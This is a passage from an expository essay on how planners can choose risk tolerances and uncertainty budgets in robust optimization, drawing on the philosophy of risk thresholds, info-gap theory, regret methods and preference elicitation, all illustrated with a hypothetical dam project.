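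| How the violations are related | Probability of at least one | Average number of violations when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| The same errors break all 100 constraints | 1% | 100 |
| Ten independent groups of ten, each failing together | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| All independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| No two can happen together | 100% | 1 |

The last row would apply if the planners knew that they had undervalued exactly one of 100 villages, but had no idea which.

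A reservoir's water level can be very likely to stay within its limits in each period and still be likely to leave them at some point. Van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues compared methods for managing reservoirs with random inflows. They found that individual chance constraints, which apply to each period separately, gave too little protection, while joint constraints, which cover all periods together, offered a good trade-off between cost and robustness.

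If the planners split a joint tolerance of 1% equally, as in the earlier example with ten constraints, each of the 100 constraints gets 0.01%. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses this split as one of its methods and notes that it ignores dependence between the constraints. If the errors in the weights are independent, the split raises each budget from 42.9 to 60.7 under the exponential bound. If the errors have a correlation of 0.05, each budget rises from 109 to about 174, provided the normal approximation holds that far into the tail. If the same errors violate all 100 constraints, the larger budgets are unnecessary, because a 1% tolerance for each constraint already limits the probability of violating any of them to 1%.

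### What each person can object to

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that a threshold can survive the skier case if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. A skier can object to a risk above 10% of being shot while innocent, but each skier's risk is only 8%, so the marksman may shoot both. In effect, they replace the joint chance constraint with a separate one for each person.

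The dam agency could likewise promise each household that its risk of being wronged is at most 1%. But this promise allows the case in the last row of the table, where each of 100 households faces a 1% risk and the agency is certain to wrong one of them.

Huemer takes this objection further with a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it costs. The threshold is again 10%. The soldier can:

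- shoot one person, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant;
- bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are all innocent with probability 10% and otherwise all combatants;
- have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

Only the single shooting puts any individual above the threshold. The individual rule therefore forbids it and permits the destruction of a city.

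Risks to the same person also add up. If the agency makes 100 decisions that each have an independent 1% chance of wronging the same household, it will probably wrong that household at least once. Huemer, like Jackson and Smith, points out that this brings the original problem back.

Someone might instead limit the total risk from a series of actions. Huemer objects that this would make criminal courts impossible in a large society. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials. If each juror had a separate allowance, a juror who had convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of guilt in the next case, while a new juror needed only 95%.

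Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that this problem affects any rule that permits some risks and forbids others by checking only whether each act's own risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Such a rule can treat the same acts differently depending on whether they are described separately or together. The rule also fails when every option exceeds the threshold. Suppose the agency must build either a dam with a 5% violation probability or an equally beneficial gas plant with a 2% probability. A 1% threshold forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the gas plant.

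### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney defends thresholds in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), using the principle of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing the dominated option is hard to justify, because the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching whatever level of value one hopes for.

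In Tarsney's example, someone has a ticket to a game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint a house. The game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Because promises are absolute, keeping one counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If the probability of the promise is 50%, the chances of reaching each level are:

| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | Infinitely good |
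|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given value, so it dominates. If the probability of the promise falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, compared with 49% for painting, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 50% without anyone having to choose it.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it gives the planners little help in setting ε. The argument rules out a dam with a 60% violation probability but provides no basis for choosing between tolerances of 1% and 2%. It also sets the same threshold for white lies as for punishing the innocent. Tarsney accepts that 50% seems much too lax for a judge and leaves room for stricter principles. Uncertainty about the other values at stake can lower the threshold. If the person's team has a one-in-three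 chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting, the threshold is 40%. With enough background uncertainty, the threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The 50% figure also depends on counting a kept promise as a great good. If painting were worth 5 with or without a promise, the game would offer a chance of 20 that painting could not match, so painting would dominate only if the promise were certain. To use the argument, the planners would have to count rejecting the dam as a great good whenever the dam would have broken the limit. Most people would not value leaving a river alone that highly.

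Tarsney answers Jackson and Smith by judging each choice separately. Killing both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices if the marksman could have shot either one alone. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, the marksman makes a single choice, which is judged by its total risk. By this reasoning, the agency could approve 100 independent plans one at a time, each with a 1% probability of violation, but might have to reject them as a package, because the chance of at least one violation would be 63%, above even Tarsney's threshold.

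Tarsney admits that such results are counterintuitive but considers the alternatives worse. One alternative is a lifetime "moral risk budget", under which a person who has used up their allowance may not take a risk that someone else still may. Splitting a 1% tolerance over 100 constraints creates a budget of this kind. Such a budget seems more reasonable for an agency, which can plan its projects together, than for a person over a lifetime.

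### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

Most of this debate concerns people who know the moral rule but not whether their act would break it. The marksman, for example, is unsure what the skiers know. Suppose instead that the marksman knows both skiers are innocent and has 8% credence that it is wrong to kill an innocent threat to save ten people. The probability of breaking a moral rule is then 8% whether the marksman shoots one skier, both, or a thousand in a thousand similar cases, because the same moral question determines whether each shooting is wrong, as in the first row of the table.

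The risks no longer accumulate, so Jackson and Smith's problem disappears. But a threshold of 10% now permits the marksman to shoot a thousand people, with an 8% chance that every killing is wrong. The planners' uncertainty probably lies between these extremes, since some errors in their weights may have a common cause and others may concern only one village or river.

The reply from individual claims is harder to apply to uncertain values, because the planners may also be unsure who has a claim. They have to decide whether the fish in the wetland have claims before they can limit the risk of wronging each individual.

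Tarsney's argument extends to uncertainty about moral rules. In another version of the example, the person knows they made the promise but is unsure whether it is binding, because they made it under the influence of a strong painkiller. The probabilities and values are the same as before, so the threshold is too. Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden would object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that uncertainty about basic moral principles has no bearing on what a person ought to do. If they are right, the planners' credences about the correct weights cannot justify a tolerance.

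Van de Poel has a more practical objection to methods that combine credences in moral theories into one score. Officials should be able to give people reasons for imposing a risk on them, such as their consent or a benefit to them, and a single score doesn't show how they weighed those reasons. A family facing eviction could likewise object that a violation probability of 0.8% doesn't show how officials weighed the reasons for imposing that risk.

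### The size of a violation

A chance constraint limits how often violations happen, but not how large they are. Suppose one version of the dam has a 0.9% chance of exceeding the limit by 154 units, and another has a 1.1% chance of exceeding it by 1 unit. With a tolerance of 1%, the planners must reject the second version and may build the first, although the first has an expected excess more than 100 times as large. Joint constraints have the same defect. The first row of the table satisfies the joint constraint, although all 100 constraints may fail at once, while the row with independent violations does not, although usually only one or two fail.

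Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, criticizes theories that ignore outcomes below a probability threshold. If these theories permit driving an ordinary car, they also permit driving one that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if the driver hits a pedestrian, because the probability of hitting someone is the same. They also don't distinguish between risks of different sizes below the threshold. If a clinician ignores risks below one in 500,000, a vaccine that kills one patient in a million is as acceptable as one that kills one in 100 million. Similarly, a planner with a tolerance of 1% would raise the violation probability from 0.01% to 0.9% for any added benefit, however small.

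Barrington also shows that dividing up an outcome can hide a risk. With a threshold of 0.3%, a commander is not allowed to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of killing 100 civilians. But if the missile would kill either 99 or 101, with a 0.2% chance of each, both outcomes fall below the threshold and the test becomes permissible. A chance constraint avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes that violate it. The problem returns if the planners replace one limit for the whole valley with separate limits for its upper and lower halves, and give each half the full tolerance.

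Ignoring the size of overruns may do little harm when they are similar in size. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) compares a chance constraint on costs with several more cautious rules, including one based on conditional value at risk. When overruns were equally frequent, that rule and the chance constraint gave equally good results in a sepsis environment and a semi-synthetic one. The paper also notes that a decision-maker can easily understand and set a frequency. These findings are less reassuring for errors in values, because nobody has a record of how large those errors are.

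The planners could take size into account by deriving the tolerance from the plan's benefit, g, and the harm a violation would do, D. The plan has positive expected value as long as the probability of a violation is below g/D. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to reconcile this with an absolute prohibition. Suppose that saving lives has a value of at most 100, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never right, but saving enough lives can justify an act with a risk of up to 10% of killing one.

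This gives a reason for a tolerance above zero and explains why it should be smaller for worse violations. But the planners need to know g and D, which both depend on the value function. They would have to measure the harm of a violation using the value functions under which the dam breaks the limit, and compare it with a benefit measured using value functions under which it doesn't. This comparison requires a common scale, and multiplying D by ten on that scale makes the tolerance ten times smaller.

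## How can the budget be chosen without a violation probability?

Planners who cannot defend a tolerance still have to decide how much protection to buy. They have several ways to do it without a violation probability, and each asks them for a different judgement:

| Procedure | What the planners supply | What they get | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the cost | The largest loss they will accept | A budget | Whether the protection is worth the loss |
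| Fix a target | A result that the plan must reach | The plan that withstands the largest error | Whether that error is large enough |
| Limit regret | Each plan's worth under each value function | A plan that is never far from the best | How much regret is too much |
| Ask questions | Answers about what matters more | A smaller set of value functions | When to stop, and how many answers may be wrong |

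The methods that cap the cost or fix a target usually start from nominal weights and half-widths, while the other two can work from a set of value functions alone.

### Reading the budget from its cost

The simplest method is to solve the robust problem for many budgets, plot the lost value against Γ, and choose the largest Γ whose loss is acceptable. In Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem, with 200 uncertain item weights, a loader who accepts a 2% loss can set Γ = 48.1. The load then stays within the limit even if any 48 items are at their maximum weight and a 49th is a tenth of the way from its nominal weight to its maximum.

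The loader still doesn't know how likely an overload is. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the binomial bound is about 0.04%. But a scale that reads 5% too low would certainly cause an overload, and the cost curve doesn't show how common such scales are.

Bertsimas and Sim also give a formula for the slope of the curve. For linear problems with a unique solution, a small increase in Γ reduces the value by z × q per unit, where z is the most that the next coefficient in line for protection can add to the total, and q is the value lost when the limit tightens by one unit. If the next weight in line could add one unit of disvalue, and the dam loses 0.3 megawatts for each unit of margin, then it loses about 0.3 megawatts for one more unit of budget. The solver computes both numbers along with the plan.

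In the knapsack, the first 36.8 units of budget reduce the value by an average of 2.3 units each. The next 45 reduce it by 2.2 each, and the remaining 118 by 1.1. The loss per unit falls because the budget covers the most damaging errors first. For the same reason, each further unit probably also brings less benefit, but nobody can say how much less without a distribution.

Sometimes the curve has a bend that suggests where to stop. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), on planning military deployments, varies the size of a set of distributions. Sizes below 0.2 left the ranking of plans unchanged, and above 0.5 the gains per unit of cost fell sharply. Between 0.3 and 0.5, plans could be made 18 percentage points more robust at 2–7% higher cost. However, the ranking used weighted scenarios, so someone had already decided how much each scenario counts.

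Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, show what is missing when there is no distribution. They size an uncertainty set around a forecast using past forecast errors. For problems where the uncertainty affects only the objective, they prove, under some regularity conditions, that

cost of more reliability = cost of a larger set ÷ density of the errors at the set's edge.

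Suppose that enlarging the set by one unit costs 3 dollars, and that 5% of errors fall within each unit near the edge. One more percentage point of reliability then requires 0.2 units and costs 60 cents. An online grocer, which Zhao and colleagues use as a case study, can estimate this density of errors from its sales records. The dam's planners can work out the cost of a larger set, but without a density they can't convert it into a cost per percentage point of reliability.

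The planners can at least ignore budgets that make no difference. In the knapsack, raising the budget from 181 to 200 changes nothing, because a budget of 181 already covers every item in any permitted load. Each item weighs at least 20, and its heaviest possible weight is at least 22. A load of 182 items with 181 at their heaviest would therefore weigh at least 4,002, which is over the limit of 4,000.

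Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, study problems in which the amount of an available resource is uncertain. Suppose a power grid can absorb 60 megawatts of wind, the forecast is 40, and the wind could supply 100. The operator pays a penalty for turning turbines off, so the worst case is too much wind. Increasing the budget can change the plan until the worst case reaches 60 megawatts, after which it only adds to the computed penalty. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh first find the range of wind that can affect the plan, then protect against the worst case within it.

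With this, the planners would not need to debate two budgets that lead to the same dam, but they would still need another way to choose when the dams differ.

### Fixing a target

Planners may find it easier to say what a plan must achieve than how much it may cost to protect. Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts there. It uses a family of sets U(α) that grow around a best guess as α increases. The robustness of a plan is

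the largest α for which the plan meets the requirement everywhere in U(α).

If the planners use budget sets as the family, the dam's robustness is 46, and Γ is now an output of the calculation. Suppose a 100-megawatt design withstands a budget of 20, an 80-megawatt design withstands 46, and a 60-megawatt design withstands 70. If the region needs 80 megawatts, the planners choose the second design and report its robustness of 46. Ben-Haim (2010) describes the remaining question, "how robust is robust enough?", as a value judgement.

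In ecology, Helen Regan and colleagues (2005) used the method to reanalyse an earlier conservation decision, treating both the probabilities and the utilities as possibly wrong.

Robust satisficing also begins with a target but measures something else. Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the decision-maker for an acceptable target, or for an acceptable loss compared with the best plan under the observed data. They then look for the decision that best attains the target as the true distribution moves away from the data. A version for uncertain numbers chooses the plan with the smallest α such that

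cost ≤ target + α × (distance from the best guess)

for every possible value of the numbers. The smallest α is the plan's fragility.

The two measures can rank designs differently. In the original dam, each weight can add one unit of disvalue and the margin is 46, so the design withstands a budget of 46. If all 200 weights are at their worst, total disvalue exceeds the limit by 154, so the fragility is 154/200 = 0.77. In a second design, each weight can add only 0.8 units, but the margin is 30. This design withstands a budget of only 37.5, yet its fragility is lower, at (160 − 30)/200 = 0.65. The original dam is therefore better by the info-gap measure, since it can tolerate a larger error before exceeding the limit, while the second design is better by the robust satisficing measure because its overruns are smaller relative to the errors that cause them.

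A target can also be easier to work with than a budget, because too large a budget may leave no feasible plan. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) gives conditions under which a simplified version of the problem has a solution for every target less demanding than the best result under the observed data.

Choosing a target still amounts to choosing the size of the set, though. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, prove that under standard convexity conditions, some optimal satisficing plan is also an optimal robust plan for a set of some size. In their example of a company locating a service hub, accepting a cost 4% above the best predicted cost leads to the same location as robust optimization with a radius of 0.1. Ma, Long and Lu (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, find a similar match between a seller's revenue target and the size of an ambiguity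 set, although the matching size is hard to compute. A target can be easier to justify because people may have reasons for it, such as a region's need for 80 megawatts, when they would have none for a radius of 0.1.

### Dependence on the best guess

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is a persistent critic of info-gap theory. His first objection in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) is that the theory is a special case of the much older maximin rule. The proof uses a game in which the decision-maker picks a plan and a number α, and Nature then picks the worst point in U(α). The payoff is α if the plan still meets the requirement at that point, and zero otherwise. The decision-maker does best by choosing the most robust plan and setting α to its robustness.

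Ben-Haim accepts that a maximin model can always describe such a choice, but denies that the two rules recommend the same plans. Suppose that with errors of size α, one plan guarantees a reward of 10 − α and another guarantees 14 − 2α. If the planners expect errors of up to 6, maximin chooses the first plan, which guarantees 4 rather than 2. But if they need a reward of at least 8, the first plan withstands errors of up to 2 and the second withstands errors of up to 3, so info-gap theory chooses the second. Both men can be right, because Sniedovich's maximin model maximizes robustness, while the one in Ben-Haim's comparison maximizes the guaranteed reward.

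The objection about the best guess matters more for the dam. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, argues that info-gap theory tests plans only near the estimate, which makes it unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. Suppose the wetland's worth could be anything from 0 to 100, and the best guess is 10. One plan floods the wetland and is acceptable if its worth is at most 15. Another spares the wetland but sacrifices farmland, and is acceptable if the wetland's worth is at least 6. Flooding stays acceptable if the guess is off by up to 5, and sparing if it is off by up to 4, so flooding ranks higher under info-gap theory. Yet sparing the wetland is acceptable over 94% of the range, and flooding it over only 15%. If the best guess were 11, sparing the wetland would rank higher.

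Ben-Haim concedes that a different best guess will usually change the decision, but replies that nobody has to believe the guess, since the analysis measures how wrong it could be before the plan fails. Ben-Haim also denies that the analysis is local, because the sets U(α) usually grow without limit. In the wetland example, however, sets larger than the one at which a plan first fails do not affect that plan's robustness. The second plan's robustness would still be 4 if the wetland's worth could be a million.

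Shares of the range, such as 94% and 15%, depend on how the planners describe the wetland's worth, just as the ratio of wetland to village does. Comparing shares is therefore not a safe alternative for values.

In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), a broader review quoted on Sniedovich's website, Hayes and colleagues object to the arbitrary way users specify errors and to ad hoc judgements of plausibility, as well as to the sensitivity to initial estimates and the local analysis. The dam's half-widths are open to the same complaint of arbitrariness. If the planners double the half-width of every weight and change nothing else, the dam's robustness falls from 46 to 23.

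Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. A plan that withstands larger errors sounds safer, possibly because people consider large errors less likely than small ones.

Ben-Haim accepts a version of this link. Under certain conditions, any change to a plan that increases its robustness also increases its probability of success, even if nobody knows that probability. This theorem could reassure a planner who has credences about unknown values but cannot state them exactly. But it assumes that a probability of success exists, so it does not support robustness when values are indeterminate.

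### Covering every budget at once

Kurtz and van Parys suggest a way to avoid committing to one budget. For every budget, they compare a plan's worst case with the worst case of the best plan for that budget. The difference is the plan's adversarial regret. They choose the plan whose largest adversarial regret over all budgets is smallest.

Suppose the agency has three designs, and total disvalue includes the harm from power shortages:

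| Design | Worst case, Γ = 0 | Worst case, Γ = 100 | Worst case, Γ = 200 | Largest adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 20 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Medium dam | 35 | 60 | 85 | 15 |
| Small dam | 60 | 70 | 80 | 40 |

The worst cases here rise linearly with Γ, so each option's largest regret is at one end of the range of Γ. The medium dam has the smallest such regret. Whatever budget the planners should have chosen, the medium dam's worst case is at most 15 units above the best available.

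The planners must still choose how to compare regrets at different budgets. If they measure regret as a percentage of the best worst case, the medium dam's regret is 75% when Γ is 0, because 35 is 75% more than 20. The large dam's regret is never above 25%, so they would choose it instead. Kurtz and van Parys describe the choice of measure as a design judgement. They also don't guarantee that the smallest regret will be small.

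### Minimax regret over value functions

An older kind of regret compares plans under each value function separately. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied it to reward functions. The regret of a plan under a value function is the value of the best plan minus the value of the chosen one, and minimax regret selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here are three plans and two value functions, one that emphasizes the village's need for power and one that emphasizes the wetland:

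| Plan | Value, village first | Value, wetland first | Regret, village first | Regret, wetland first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Small dam | 75 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| No dam | 45 | 50 | 55 | 0 |

Minimax regret chooses the small dam, with a largest regret of 25. Maximin chooses no dam, because it is worth at least 45 under both functions.

Using regret avoids part of the problem of finding a common scale. Adding a constant to one value function raises every plan's value equally, including the best plan's, so the regrets stay the same. Multiplying a value function by a constant does change its regrets. If the wetland-first values were four times as large, the small dam's largest regret would be 60 and minimax regret would choose no dam.

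The minimax regret choice also depends on which plans are compared. Suppose someone proposes a nature reserve worth 20 under the village-first function and 95 under the other. The small dam's largest regret rises to 60, while that of building nothing stays at 55, so minimax regret now selects building nothing. Adding the reserve changes the choice even though the rule would not select the reserve, whose largest regret is 80.

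Kurtz and van Parys also object that regret gives missed opportunities as much weight as disasters. In their hub example, for every size of error, the location with the lowest maximum regret had a worse worst-case outcome than the location chosen by ignoring uncertainty. Minimax regret is also hard to compute in general, even when the original problem is linear.

### Shrinking the set with questions

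Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide what to ask. Suppose the planners think the right value function might be any mixture of the two in the table. Including the mixtures does not change the largest regrets. The planners then ask whether the wetland-first function should get more than half of the weight. If the answer is no, the minimax-regret choice is the large dam, with a regret of at most 5. If it is yes, the choice is no dam, with a regret of at most 7.5. One question cuts the largest regret from 25 to at most 7.5. The planners can stop asking when the remaining regret is too small to justify another question.

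Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage developed a version of preference robust optimization that uses answers more cautiously, by maximizing the worst-case expected utility. In the example, if the wetland-first function deserves at most half of the weight, the large dam is worth at least 50, the small dam at least 55 and no dam at least 45. Their rule would therefore select the small dam, while minimax regret selects the large one after the same answer.

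Preferences elicited in this way can also be expressed as targets. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) extends earlier work on targets to outcomes with several attributes, such as power, housing and wildlife. It uses a series of targets, one for each level of satisfaction, so the planners wouldn't have to pick just one.

With these methods, the person's answers determine the set of value functions, so Γ is unnecessary. Further questions can keep shrinking the set if the person's values are unknown, but if the values are indeterminate, questions stop helping once only admissible value functions remain. The planners may still have a regret of 7.5 at that point, but this is no longer a loss that better information could prevent.

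### A budget for wrong answers

People make mistakes when they answer interview questions, and one mistake can exclude the correct value function. Phebe Vayanos and co-authors therefore allow a limited amount of inconsistency in the answers. This limit is also an uncertainty budget, but it applies to the interview.

Take the earlier example in which the wetland matters between one and four times as much as the village, and the dam breaks the limit if the ratio is above 2.5. The planners ask a resident whether the ratio is above 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The resident says yes to the first two and no to the rest. Suppose that each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others:

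| Wrong answers allowed | Ratios that remain | Share of interviews with no more errors than this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 2.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 92% |
| 2 | 1 to 3.5 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 99.95% |

An answer is wrong exactly when it conflicts with the resident's true ratio. If the planners allow two wrong answers, the remaining range therefore contains the true ratio whenever at most two answers are wrong, which happens in 99.1% of interviews. This is a real frequency because the answers vary between interviews, even though the true ratio doesn't. At a tolerance of 1%, the planners must allow two wrong answers, and they reject the dam because the range extends beyond 2.5.

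They can also estimate the error rate without knowing the true ratio. If they ask a question twice, and each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the two answers will differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. The planners can observe that 18% and calculate the error rate from it. They have no similar way to estimate how often the wetland's true worth lies far from its nominal value, since that worth doesn't change from one interview to the next.

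Repeating the questions can even make the budget unnecessary. If the planners ask each question nine times and take the majority answer, all five majorities are correct in about 99.6% of interviews. The planners can then allow no errors, which narrows the range to between 2 and 2.5, and the dam passes.

All of this assumes that mistakes are independent, and repeating a question does not correct a misunderstanding. A resident with no settled view on whether the ratio is above 2.5 may say yes about half the time, and taking the majority of those answers will then produce a yes or no even though the resident is undecided.
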